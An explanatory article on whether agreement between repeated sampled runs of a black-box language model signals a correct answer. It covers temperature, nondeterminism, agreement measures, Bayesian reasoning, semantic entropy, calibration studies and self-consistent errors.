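# Agreement between repeated runs as a reliability signal when probing black-box models

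## What it means for repeated runs of a model to agree

Black-box probing means learning about an AI model only from its outputs to chosen inputs, without access to its weights, internal states or hidden instructions. Outside auditors often have to work this way because many companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Suppose an auditor asks such a model for the month of the newest document in its training data, a date the developer has never published. The model answers "March 2025" and gives the same answer when the auditor asks again in a new conversation.

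Researchers disagree about whether an answer deserves more trust when repeated runs of a model agree on it, though most people would trust it a little more. Some researchers take agreement as evidence that the answer is correct. Others hold that it shows only how certain the model is, and a model can be certain but wrong. A third group accepts agreement as evidence once someone has tested it on questions with known answers. Comparing repeated runs is common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has advised customers to sample several times and compare the outputs. Agreement among runs of the same model is called self-consistency, which is also the name of a 2022 method that samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Whether agreement indicates correctness matters most when there is little other evidence, such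 as when someone reconstructs a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it) from its replies.

### Sampling, temperature and separate runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

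Temperature, written $T$, controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest tokens. The software divides each number $z_i$ by $T$ before it applies softmax, so that token $i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while raising it gives the others more of a chance. Suppose that at $T=1$ a model gives "March" a probability of 0.7, "June" 0.2 and "December" 0.1. The probability of "March" rises to about 0.91 at $T=0.5$ and falls to about 0.52 at $T=2$. An auditor would see about nine in ten replies agree at $T=0.5$ but only about five in ten at $T=2$, although the model itself is unchanged. An agreement rate therefore means little without the temperature.

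A run is one fresh query or conversation that carries nothing over from earlier ones. Repeating a question inside the same conversation doesn't produce a second run, because the model's input then includes its first answer, which makes that answer easy to repeat. The input can include the first answer even if the auditor doesn't resend it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe message threads, a feature in which the server keeps the conversation and each later request contains only the new messages. The auditor therefore has to start a new conversation rather than just send a new request.

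Cached replies cause a different problem. Some software stores a response and returns the stored copy when the same request comes in again. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) lists the reuse of responses among the ways to make a program behave identically every time, which is useful to a programmer and useless to an auditor, who would be counting one answer twice. (Prompt caching, which several providers offer, is harmless here. It saves the processed input, and the model still samples a new reply.)

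Separate runs also require a temperature above zero. At zero, the software picks the most likely token at every step, so in theory each run repeats the same calculation and gives the same reply. The auditor then learns no more from ten identical replies than from the first.

In practice, even repeated runs at temperature zero can differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

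The cause is how servers do arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server also processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines with ones whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

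According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, answers vary at temperature zero only on the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, whereas sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain. An auditor who sees two runs at temperature zero disagree can therefore infer a near-tie, but learns very little if they agree.

Repeated runs can differ more when outputs are long, because a long text has more places where two possible next tokens are nearly tied, and each near-tie can change everything after it. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to pick out the legal issues in Italian tax-court judgments, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. They ran the whole procedure twice on 50 judgments. The first run listed 78 issues and the second 83, with 63 in common, for an F1 score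 of 78.3% (twice the number of shared items divided by the total in both lists). F1 was 73.2% on the legal citations within the shared issues. Two human experts working separately agreed more closely, at 88.1% on issues and 97.1% on citations. Part of the gap on citations arises because the two runs often worded the same issue slightly differently, which called for slightly different references. Even so, 7 of the 63 shared issues had no citation in common.

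Auditors can no longer choose the temperature for many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests, because some values return an error. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that gives 1 as the only value the model supports. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) dealt with the same restriction by running GPT-5 three times on one task and comparing the results. One benefit is that auditors are less likely to collect ten near-copies at temperature zero and treat them as ten independent runs. But where providers fix the setting, outsiders cannot match two models' temperatures, so a difference in agreement between the models may reflect the settings as much as what the models learned.

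### Three measures of agreement

Return to the auditor, who now has ten separate runs. Seven give March 2025, two give June 2025 and one gives December 2024.

The simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 7/10 or 0.7. It depends on a rule for when two answers count as the same. The rule is trivial on a multiple-choice test, where each answer is a single letter, but exact match works badly on free text. The 1,000 Feynman biographies score 0.078 by exact match, although they all give the same date of birth. The share also doesn't show how the minority splits. It would still be 0.7 if the other three runs had named three different months.

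Entropy takes the whole split into account. The auditor first sorts the replies into clusters of meaning, so that "March 2025" and "the latest material is from March of 2025" fall together. A common test puts two replies in one cluster if each entails the other, and a second language model can do the judging. With $p_k$ as the share of runs in cluster $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

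in units called nats. Entropy measures disagreement, so low is good. It is 0 when all ten runs agree and $\ln 10$, about 2.30, when all ten differ. With the three minority runs on three different months it would be 0.94, a difference that the share of the commonest answer misses.

The third measure is the average similarity between pairs of replies, and it needs no clusters. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Agreement is the mean cosine over all pairs of replies, of which ten replies make 45.

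The weakness of mean cosine similarity is that embeddings also reflect subject and style. In the auditor's sample, the replies name the same month in 22 of the 45 pairs and different months in the other 23. Suppose the matching pairs score 1. The others might well score 0.8, because they are short sentences about training data that differ only in a date. The mean is then about 0.90, which looks like near-unanimity. Ten replies naming ten different months would still score 0.80. Mean cosine can therefore hardly detect disagreement when the disputed fact is one word in an otherwise standard sentence.

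*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such measures match what people mean by consistency. The study used 100 prompts, half of them questions about short stories and half real user requests to chatbots. One of three small open models answered each prompt ten times, and 2,976 online participants rated pairs of answers from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The researchers averaged the ratings to give each answer a consistency score, which measures how similar it is to the other nine, and compared these scores with the automatic ones.

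Of the existing methods, the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding-based measure, came closest to the human scores and did better than entropy over clusters of meaning. Its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order. Wu and colleagues also built a combined score that did about as well, but it uses the model's internal token probabilities, which a black-box prober usually can't see.

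A correlation of 0.80 is decent for ranking a large collection of answers but much less reassuring for any one probe. When one model wrote ten responses to a request for "a recipe for a unique dessert", people rated their consistency at 0.30 on a scale up to 1. The embedding score was 0.63, probably because recipes share a vocabulary and layout even when the desserts differ. Embeddings can also underestimate consistency. People rated ten short texts about introversion at 0.77, while the embedding score was 0.51. On individual pairs of answers, the automatic measures mostly matched human ratings less closely for the real requests than for the story questions. For the Llama model, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Auditors' questions are probably closer to the real requests. The study covers only small models and fairly short answers, so its exact figures may not carry over to the systems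 auditors most want to probe.

### Reliability and validity

Wu and colleagues also distinguish consistency from accuracy, though they say consistency may help to predict accuracy. Measurement theory has long made the same distinction between reliability, which means getting the same reading each time, and validity, which means getting the right reading.

If a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too much, a person who weighs 70 kilos will read 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, but its reading is wrong. Taking more readings and averaging them won't help, because averaging removes only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. To find the two-kilo error, somebody has to put a known weight on the scale.

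A language model can give the same wrong answer in every sampled run, which is called a self-consistent error. If the newest document in the training data dates from June 2025 but the model answers "March 2025" in all ten runs, the share of the most common answer is 1 and the entropy is 0, even though the answer is wrong.

Making a model more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents, in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. In 40% of these combinations, overall accuracy was highest at a temperature above zero, so the most repeatable setting is often not the most accurate. The differences were mostly modest, however, and are not a reason to raise the temperature.

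### AUROC and calibration

Researchers use two kinds of score to measure whether agreement tracks correctness. Both require ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the model.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model answers five test questions. Its three correct answers have agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has higher agreement in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we add one self-consistent error, a wrong answer with agreement of 1, it outranks all three correct answers. The AUROC drops to 5/9, or 0.56, which is only slightly better than guessing.

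Calibration is how closely a stated or inferred confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Suppose the most common answer to each of 100 questions appears in 70% of runs. If 70 of those answers are right, that percentage is well calibrated, at that level, as a probability of being correct. If only 50 are right, it overstates the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

A score can have a good AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every agreement figure in the five-question example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order doesn't change, but it changes what the figures mean when read as probabilities. AUROC matters to an auditor who is deciding which of many answers to check first. An auditor who wants to put a probability on "March 2025" needs calibration, but has no ground truth for that question. The calibration figures have to come from other questions,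 and using them here assumes that the model's errors about its own training data are much like its errors about things people can check.

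## The case for treating agreement as evidence of a correct answer

The auditor's question has one correct month and many wrong ones. The scatter argument is that a model that learned the month in training should give it in most runs, while a model that didn't learn it has to make one up, and there is no obvious reason for its made-up answers to match across runs. So if ten runs all answer "March 2025", the model probably learned the date.

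Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, attribute differences between runs to the model's training data. Lionel Messi appears often in training text, so a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so sampling will pick different ones in different runs.

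### What two matching runs are worth

Bayes' theorem turns the argument into a number. Let $p$ be the probability, before any run, that the model has the answer. Let $a$ be the probability that two runs agree if it does, and $c$ the probability that they agree if it is inventing. The model has the answer and the runs agree with probability $pa$. It is inventing and the runs still agree with probability $(1-p)c$. Once the auditor has seen two runs agree, the probability that the model has the answer is therefore

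$$P(\text{has it} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)c}$$

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the date ($p = 0.5$), and that two runs would agree 90% of the time if it did ($a = 0.9$). If invented dates match 5% of the time ($c = 0.05$), the probability that the model has the date, given two matching replies, is $0.45/(0.45+0.025)$, or about 0.95. If they match 80% of the time ($c = 0.8$), that probability falls to $0.45/(0.45+0.40)$, or about 0.53, and the auditor can't tell from the two replies which case applies.

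Agreement multiplies the odds that the model has the answer by $a/c$, where $a$ is the probability that runs agree when the model has the answer and $c$ is the probability that they agree when it is inventing one. If $a$ is 0.9, that factor is 18 when $c$ is 0.05 and only 1.125 when $c$ is 0.8. If $c$ equals $a$, agreement provides no evidence. Since $a$ is usually close to 1 and can't exceed it, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on $c$.

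That rate depends on how evenly the inventions spread. If an inventing model gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, two separate runs both give it with probability $q_k^2$, so

$$c = \sum_k q_k^2$$

An even spread over 20 months gives $c = 20 \times (1/20)^2 = 0.05$. If nine invented answers in ten name the same month, $c$ is at least 0.81, however many other months the model could have named. The scatter argument therefore works only if there are many possible wrong answers and the model spreads its wrong answers fairly evenly among them. The argument gives no reason to expect an even spread, so evidence for one has to come from experiments.

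### From voting to semantic entropy

The earliest of the main methods used agreement to choose an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, lead to the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model answers the question 40 times at a temperature above zero, and a program then selects the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

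In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered 40 when it always took the most likely token. Two sampled runs answered 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Their agreement is evidence for 25 because correct methods must all give the same answer, while different mistakes would usually give different ones.

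Majority voting across runs raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common sense. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to that solution didn't help (74.1% on GSM8K), because the probabilities were similar. Agreement between runs therefore provided information that the probability of a single run did not. Accuracy was also higher when the majority was larger, and Wang and colleagues suggested using the majority's size to estimate the model's uncertainty. How much voting improves accuracy depends on whether the runs err independently, which is also a condition of Condorcet's theorem on majority voting.

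Voting requires answers that a program can count. To find false statements in free text, Manakul and his co-authors had the model write one main response at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1. In the best of their five variants, a second model checks whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the main response. The sentence's score is roughly the share of samples that don't support it. Another variant, which needs much less computation, finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, on the theory that a word few other runs use was probably invented. This variant also worked fairly well.

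The researchers tested the method on 238 passages that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about individual people. Human annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. The researchers scored the method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of correct picks, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The best variant scored 93% at picking out inaccurate sentences, compared with 73% for random picking, and 67% at picking out accurate ones, compared with 27% for random picking. An auditor who wants to use the method to rely on an agreed answer needs it to pick out accurate sentences. It did this much better than chance, but about a third of the sentences it picked as accurate were not. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the score for accurate sentences rose to 73%.

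One variant of SelfCheckGPT uses an early version of the Bayesian calculation. It turns each sentence into questions, answers them from every sample and counts the matches. Manakul and colleagues assumed that a sentence was as likely to be true as false, and that answers would match 80% of the time for true sentences and 20% for false ones. Each match multiplies the odds of truth by four, so five matches in a row give odds of 1,024 to 1. But the researchers set both rates by hand. If false sentences matched 70% of the time, the same five matches would give odds of only about 2 to 1. The calculation also treats the samples as independent. In their test, the Bayesian formula by itself did slightly worse than a plain count of mismatches, and beat it only after they gave less weight to questions that a sample couldn't answer.

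*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle answers that differ only in wording. Semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters of answers that share a meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped into one cluster.

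They also had OPT-30B, an open model, answer each question ten times and counted the distinct meanings among its answers. On TriviaQA, a trivia test without reference material, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Answers varied more in meaning on both tests when the model was wrong, but on CoQA even the ten answers to a question it got wrong typically had only one or two meanings. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

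The 2023 method requires token probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a version that needs only the text, and reported that it performed about as well. It estimates the probability of each cluster as the share of runs that fall in it. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clusters and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

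Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein in some runs and a wrong variant in others. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and false answers given in pursuit of a reward. Their claim therefore does not cover self-consistent errors, and they write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

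In the formula, this restricts the claim to errors for which $c$ is low by definition. Whether agreement is good evidence in general then depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues think a large share are. They point out that semantic entropy predicted mistakes better than a classifier trained on the model's internal states, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error. That is reasonable evidence about the models they tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, but the share could easily differ in other models.

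### Reading frequency as a probability

An auditor can read "seven runs in ten" as a 70% chance of being right only if agreement is well calibrated. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They asked models the same question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right.

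Accuracy rose with answer frequency in every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. When asked instead to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

The o1-preview result is about as strong as evidence for this position could be, but SimpleQA is unusually favorable to the argument that wrong answers scatter. About a third of its answers are dates and a quarter are people, so there are many wrong answers a model could guess.

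Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They tested five commercial models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral) on three sets of open-ended questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, and used a language model to group the answers by meaning. An answer's frequency was again better calibrated than the model's stated confidence for the large majority of pairings of model and question set.

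The same study explains why the frequency of the top answer tends to be too high. Suppose a model says "March" half the time and "June" half the time. Ten runs usually won't split evenly, so the share of the leading month will average about 0.62, although its true probability is 0.5. The remedy is to choose the answer from one set of runs and measure its frequency in another. An auditor who got "March 2025" in seven runs out of ten should do ten more and count how often it appears in the new set. The correction matters most when two answers are close and makes almost no difference when one is far ahead. It can't detect a self-consistent error, because it only improves the estimate of how often the model will repeat its answer.

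### Agreement compared with other signals

An imperfect signal can be worth using if the alternatives are worse. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false output on 17 datasets that range from trivia to code and the use of software tools. They ran the full tests on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and drew five samples per question for the methods that need them.

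On Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of these models, agreement between samples was the best signal available to an outside auditor who sees only text. Three methods based on agreement had average AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the model's stated confidence. The best method that used the model's internal states, which such an auditor can't see, scored 0.75.

The ranking of the methods changes with the model and the task. On question answering with Qwen3-14B, stated confidence scored 0.64 and the three agreement methods scored 0.60 to 0.63. With Llama-3.1-8B, one version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 on maths word problems but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on questions that require scientific theorems. The version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities scored 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. Farquhar and colleagues reported a much higher 0.790, but they used different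 models and twice as many samples, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Some recent studies publish enough detail to work out $c$, which none of these scores gives directly. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, which makes 520 pairs of prompt and model. Fifty prompts were maths problems from GSM8K, 50 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 30 asked for text that obeys a rule, such as a sentence about the weather with no digits in it. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers used the entropy of the five answers to predict whether the majority answer was wrong.

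The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few errors. The study also reports that its measure does as well as semantic entropy, but this means little because the two measures are practically the same on tasks with such short answers.

All five runs agreed in 421 of the 520 pairs, and the agreed answer was wrong in 40 of these, or 9.5%. In the 99 pairs with any disagreement, the majority answer was wrong in 61, or 61.6%. These results strongly support using agreement to decide which answers to check. Accepting only unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from 81% to 90.5%, but would have set aside about a fifth of the pairs.

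The counts also provide values for the formula if "agree" now means that all five runs match and "has it" means that the majority answer is right. The majority was right in 419 pairs, so $p$ is about 0.81. Of those pairs, 381 were unanimous, so $a$ is about 0.91. Of the 101 pairs where the majority was wrong, 40 were unanimous, so $c$ is about 0.40. Unanimity therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 2.3. Unanimous answers were right 90.5% of the time, but much of that accuracy comes from the models usually being right to begin with. If the models got only half the questions right, with the same $a$ and $c$, a unanimous answer would be right about 70% of the time.

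Even 0.40 is probably too low for an auditor's purposes. On the rule-following prompts, the researchers counted two replies as the same answer if both obeyed the rule or both broke it, so they had to know which replies were correct before they could measure agreement. The signal worked far better on these prompts (AUROC 0.963) than on maths (0.680) or multiple choice (0.656). According to the study's accuracy figures, 30 of the 101 errors were on the rule-following prompts, and a score of 0.963 is possible only if the runs disagreed in at least 28 of those. That leaves at least 38 unanimous errors among the 71 on maths and multiple choice, which is more than half.

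*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers, running each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve conditions, but the Spearman correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59.

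On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs for 77% of the results. Of these high-agreement answers, 52% were right, only slightly more than the 48% of all its GPQA results that were right. If 80% of runs counts as agreement, $a$ is about 0.83 and $c$ is about 0.71. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, but a small check on newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence.

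A test with four options, such as GPQA, is a hard case for the scatter argument. With only three wrong answers per question, two wrong runs will coincide a third of the time even if the model spreads its errors evenly. AIME has 999 wrong answers per question, and there the correlation was higher for every model and prompt, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This is consistent with the scatter argument, though the tests also differ in subject, so the number of wrong answers may not be the only reason. Having the model reason first also seems to help. When GPT-4.1 mini worked step by step on GPQA, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% when it didn't.

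## The case that agreement shows only how certain the model is

The scatter argument assumes that a model without the answer will invent different ones in different runs. Critics point out that every run draws from the same probabilities. Repeated runs therefore show which answer the model gives most often and how strongly it favours that answer. A wrong date that appeared many times in the training data can recur as consistently as the right one would have. On this view, ten replies of "March 2025" show that the model is certain, but not whether it is right.

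Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single run is right, and let $m$ be the number of runs, which is odd so that one answer always has a majority. For any positive $\gamma$,

$$\rho \ge \tfrac12+\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

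$$\rho \le \tfrac12-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{majority wrong}) \ge 1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If each run is right 70% of the time, taking the majority of 11 runs cuts the error rate from 30% to 8%. If each run is right only 30% of the time, taking the majority raises the error rate from 70% to 92%. Extra runs make a wrong majority as stable as a right one, so an observer generally can't tell the two cases apart without outside information.

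### Errors that every run repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined and counted self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's main answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

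The definition is strict in that a wrong answer appearing in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent, but the low temperature makes unanimity more likely. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. All 15 samples would give the likelier answer 21% of the time at temperature 1 and 83% of the time at 0.5. Auditors of models that allow only a temperature of 1 should therefore expect fewer self-consistent errors by this definition.

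The researchers counted errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

They then tested whether existing methods could detect each kind of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy, which measures how far the samples differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. Across all four models and both datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

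The low scores follow largely from the definition. If every wrong answer in a test set has an entropy of about zero, no right answer can have noticeably lower entropy, so the AUROC can't rise much above 0.5. It falls below 0.5 when some of the right answers vary. Methods that don't measure agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. On the same model and dataset, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors are therefore harder to distinguish from correct answers even with access to the model's internal states.

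Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. They found that the errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and other pairs may share more of their errors.

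The researchers used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's internal states scores it. The final score is a weighted average of that result and the score from the first model's own probe. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. An outside auditor can't read the internal states of the model under test, but could run an open model as the verifier. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The auditor would still need answers already marked right or wrong to train the probe.

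### Why scale matters

The trend with model size matters because it changes the share of errors a consistency check could catch. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 80 inconsistent errors but still 50 self-consistent ones. The check could catch up to 300 of the small model's 350 errors, or 86%, but at most 80 of the larger model's 130, or 62%.

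In this example, unanimity is weaker evidence of a right answer for the larger model, even though that model's unanimous answers are more accurate. If all the right answers are unanimous, the small model gives 700 unanimous answers, of which 7.1% are wrong, and the larger model gives 920, of which 5.4% are wrong. But the chance $c$ that a wrong answer is unanimous rises from 50/350, or 0.14, to 50/130, or 0.38, so unanimity multiplies the odds of a right answer by 7 for the small model and by only 2.6 for the larger one. The larger model's unanimous answers are more accurate because it gets more questions right overall, which doesn't help an auditor who asks about something the model probably never learned.

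### Invented answers that repeat

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four types, which give the scheme its name, by which kind of check could find them. The type depends on whether the answer repeats across runs and how high a probability the model gives to the tokens in it.

| | Answer varies between runs | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: a consistency check can find it | Entrenched: neither consistency nor token probability reveals it |
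| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: both checks can find it | Knotted: token probability can reveal it, consistency can't |

A second model acting as a judge could in principle find all four types, but it will miss an Entrenched error if it shares the misconception. Many outside auditors can't see token probabilities, so they can't tell a Knotted error from an Entrenched one.

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples per question at temperature 1. One dataset, SelfAware, supplied questions that have no answer, so the right response is to admit uncertainty. Llama failed to do so on 93% of them, GPT-4o on 91% and Gemini on 88%. These rates may be too high, because a program graded the replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and may have counted some sensible replies as made-up answers.

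For Llama, 62% of the replies to these questions were Entrenched. The model usually invented an answer, and in most cases the invention was repeatable. The shares for GPT-4o and Gemini were 72% and 71%, but they aren't evidence of repetition, because the agreement score used to classify their replies had the same value on every question. The AUROCs are better evidence. On SelfAware, all six agreement scores in the study had AUROCs below 0.5 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and the best AUROC for Llama was 0.59. High agreement therefore gave almost no help in telling an admission of ignorance from an invention.

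A result on PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities, suggests how repeated runs can agree on a made-up answer. PopQA uses fixed templates, such as asking for a person's occupation. When the person was obscure, GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes gave the most common answer for that template, such as "politician", and repeated it with high confidence. This is a shared prior, a tendency from training that pushes all runs towards the same answer whether or not it is true. A model that never learned the date of its newest training document could similarly settle on a default month, and all ten of the auditor's runs might name it.

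The comparison between models gives mixed support to the worry that scale makes agreement less useful. On TriviaQA, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama, which answered 59% of the questions correctly, but 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini, which both answered more than 80% correctly. On PopQA, agreement was more useful for the two stronger models, with an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini, compared with 0.67 for Llama.

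### What post-training does to agreement

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Agreement seems to track accuracy better before post-training than after.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-training could break this calibration. *SupportCal* (2026) also finds that base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

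*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95. (The average is a geometric mean, so length alone doesn't lower it.) The base models made between 38 and 104 of these errors each, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10-fold to 35-fold depending on the model.

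Part of the increase comes from the chat format used to question post-trained models. When the researchers questioned three of the models without this format, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base versions, so the rest of the increase comes from changes to the models themselves.

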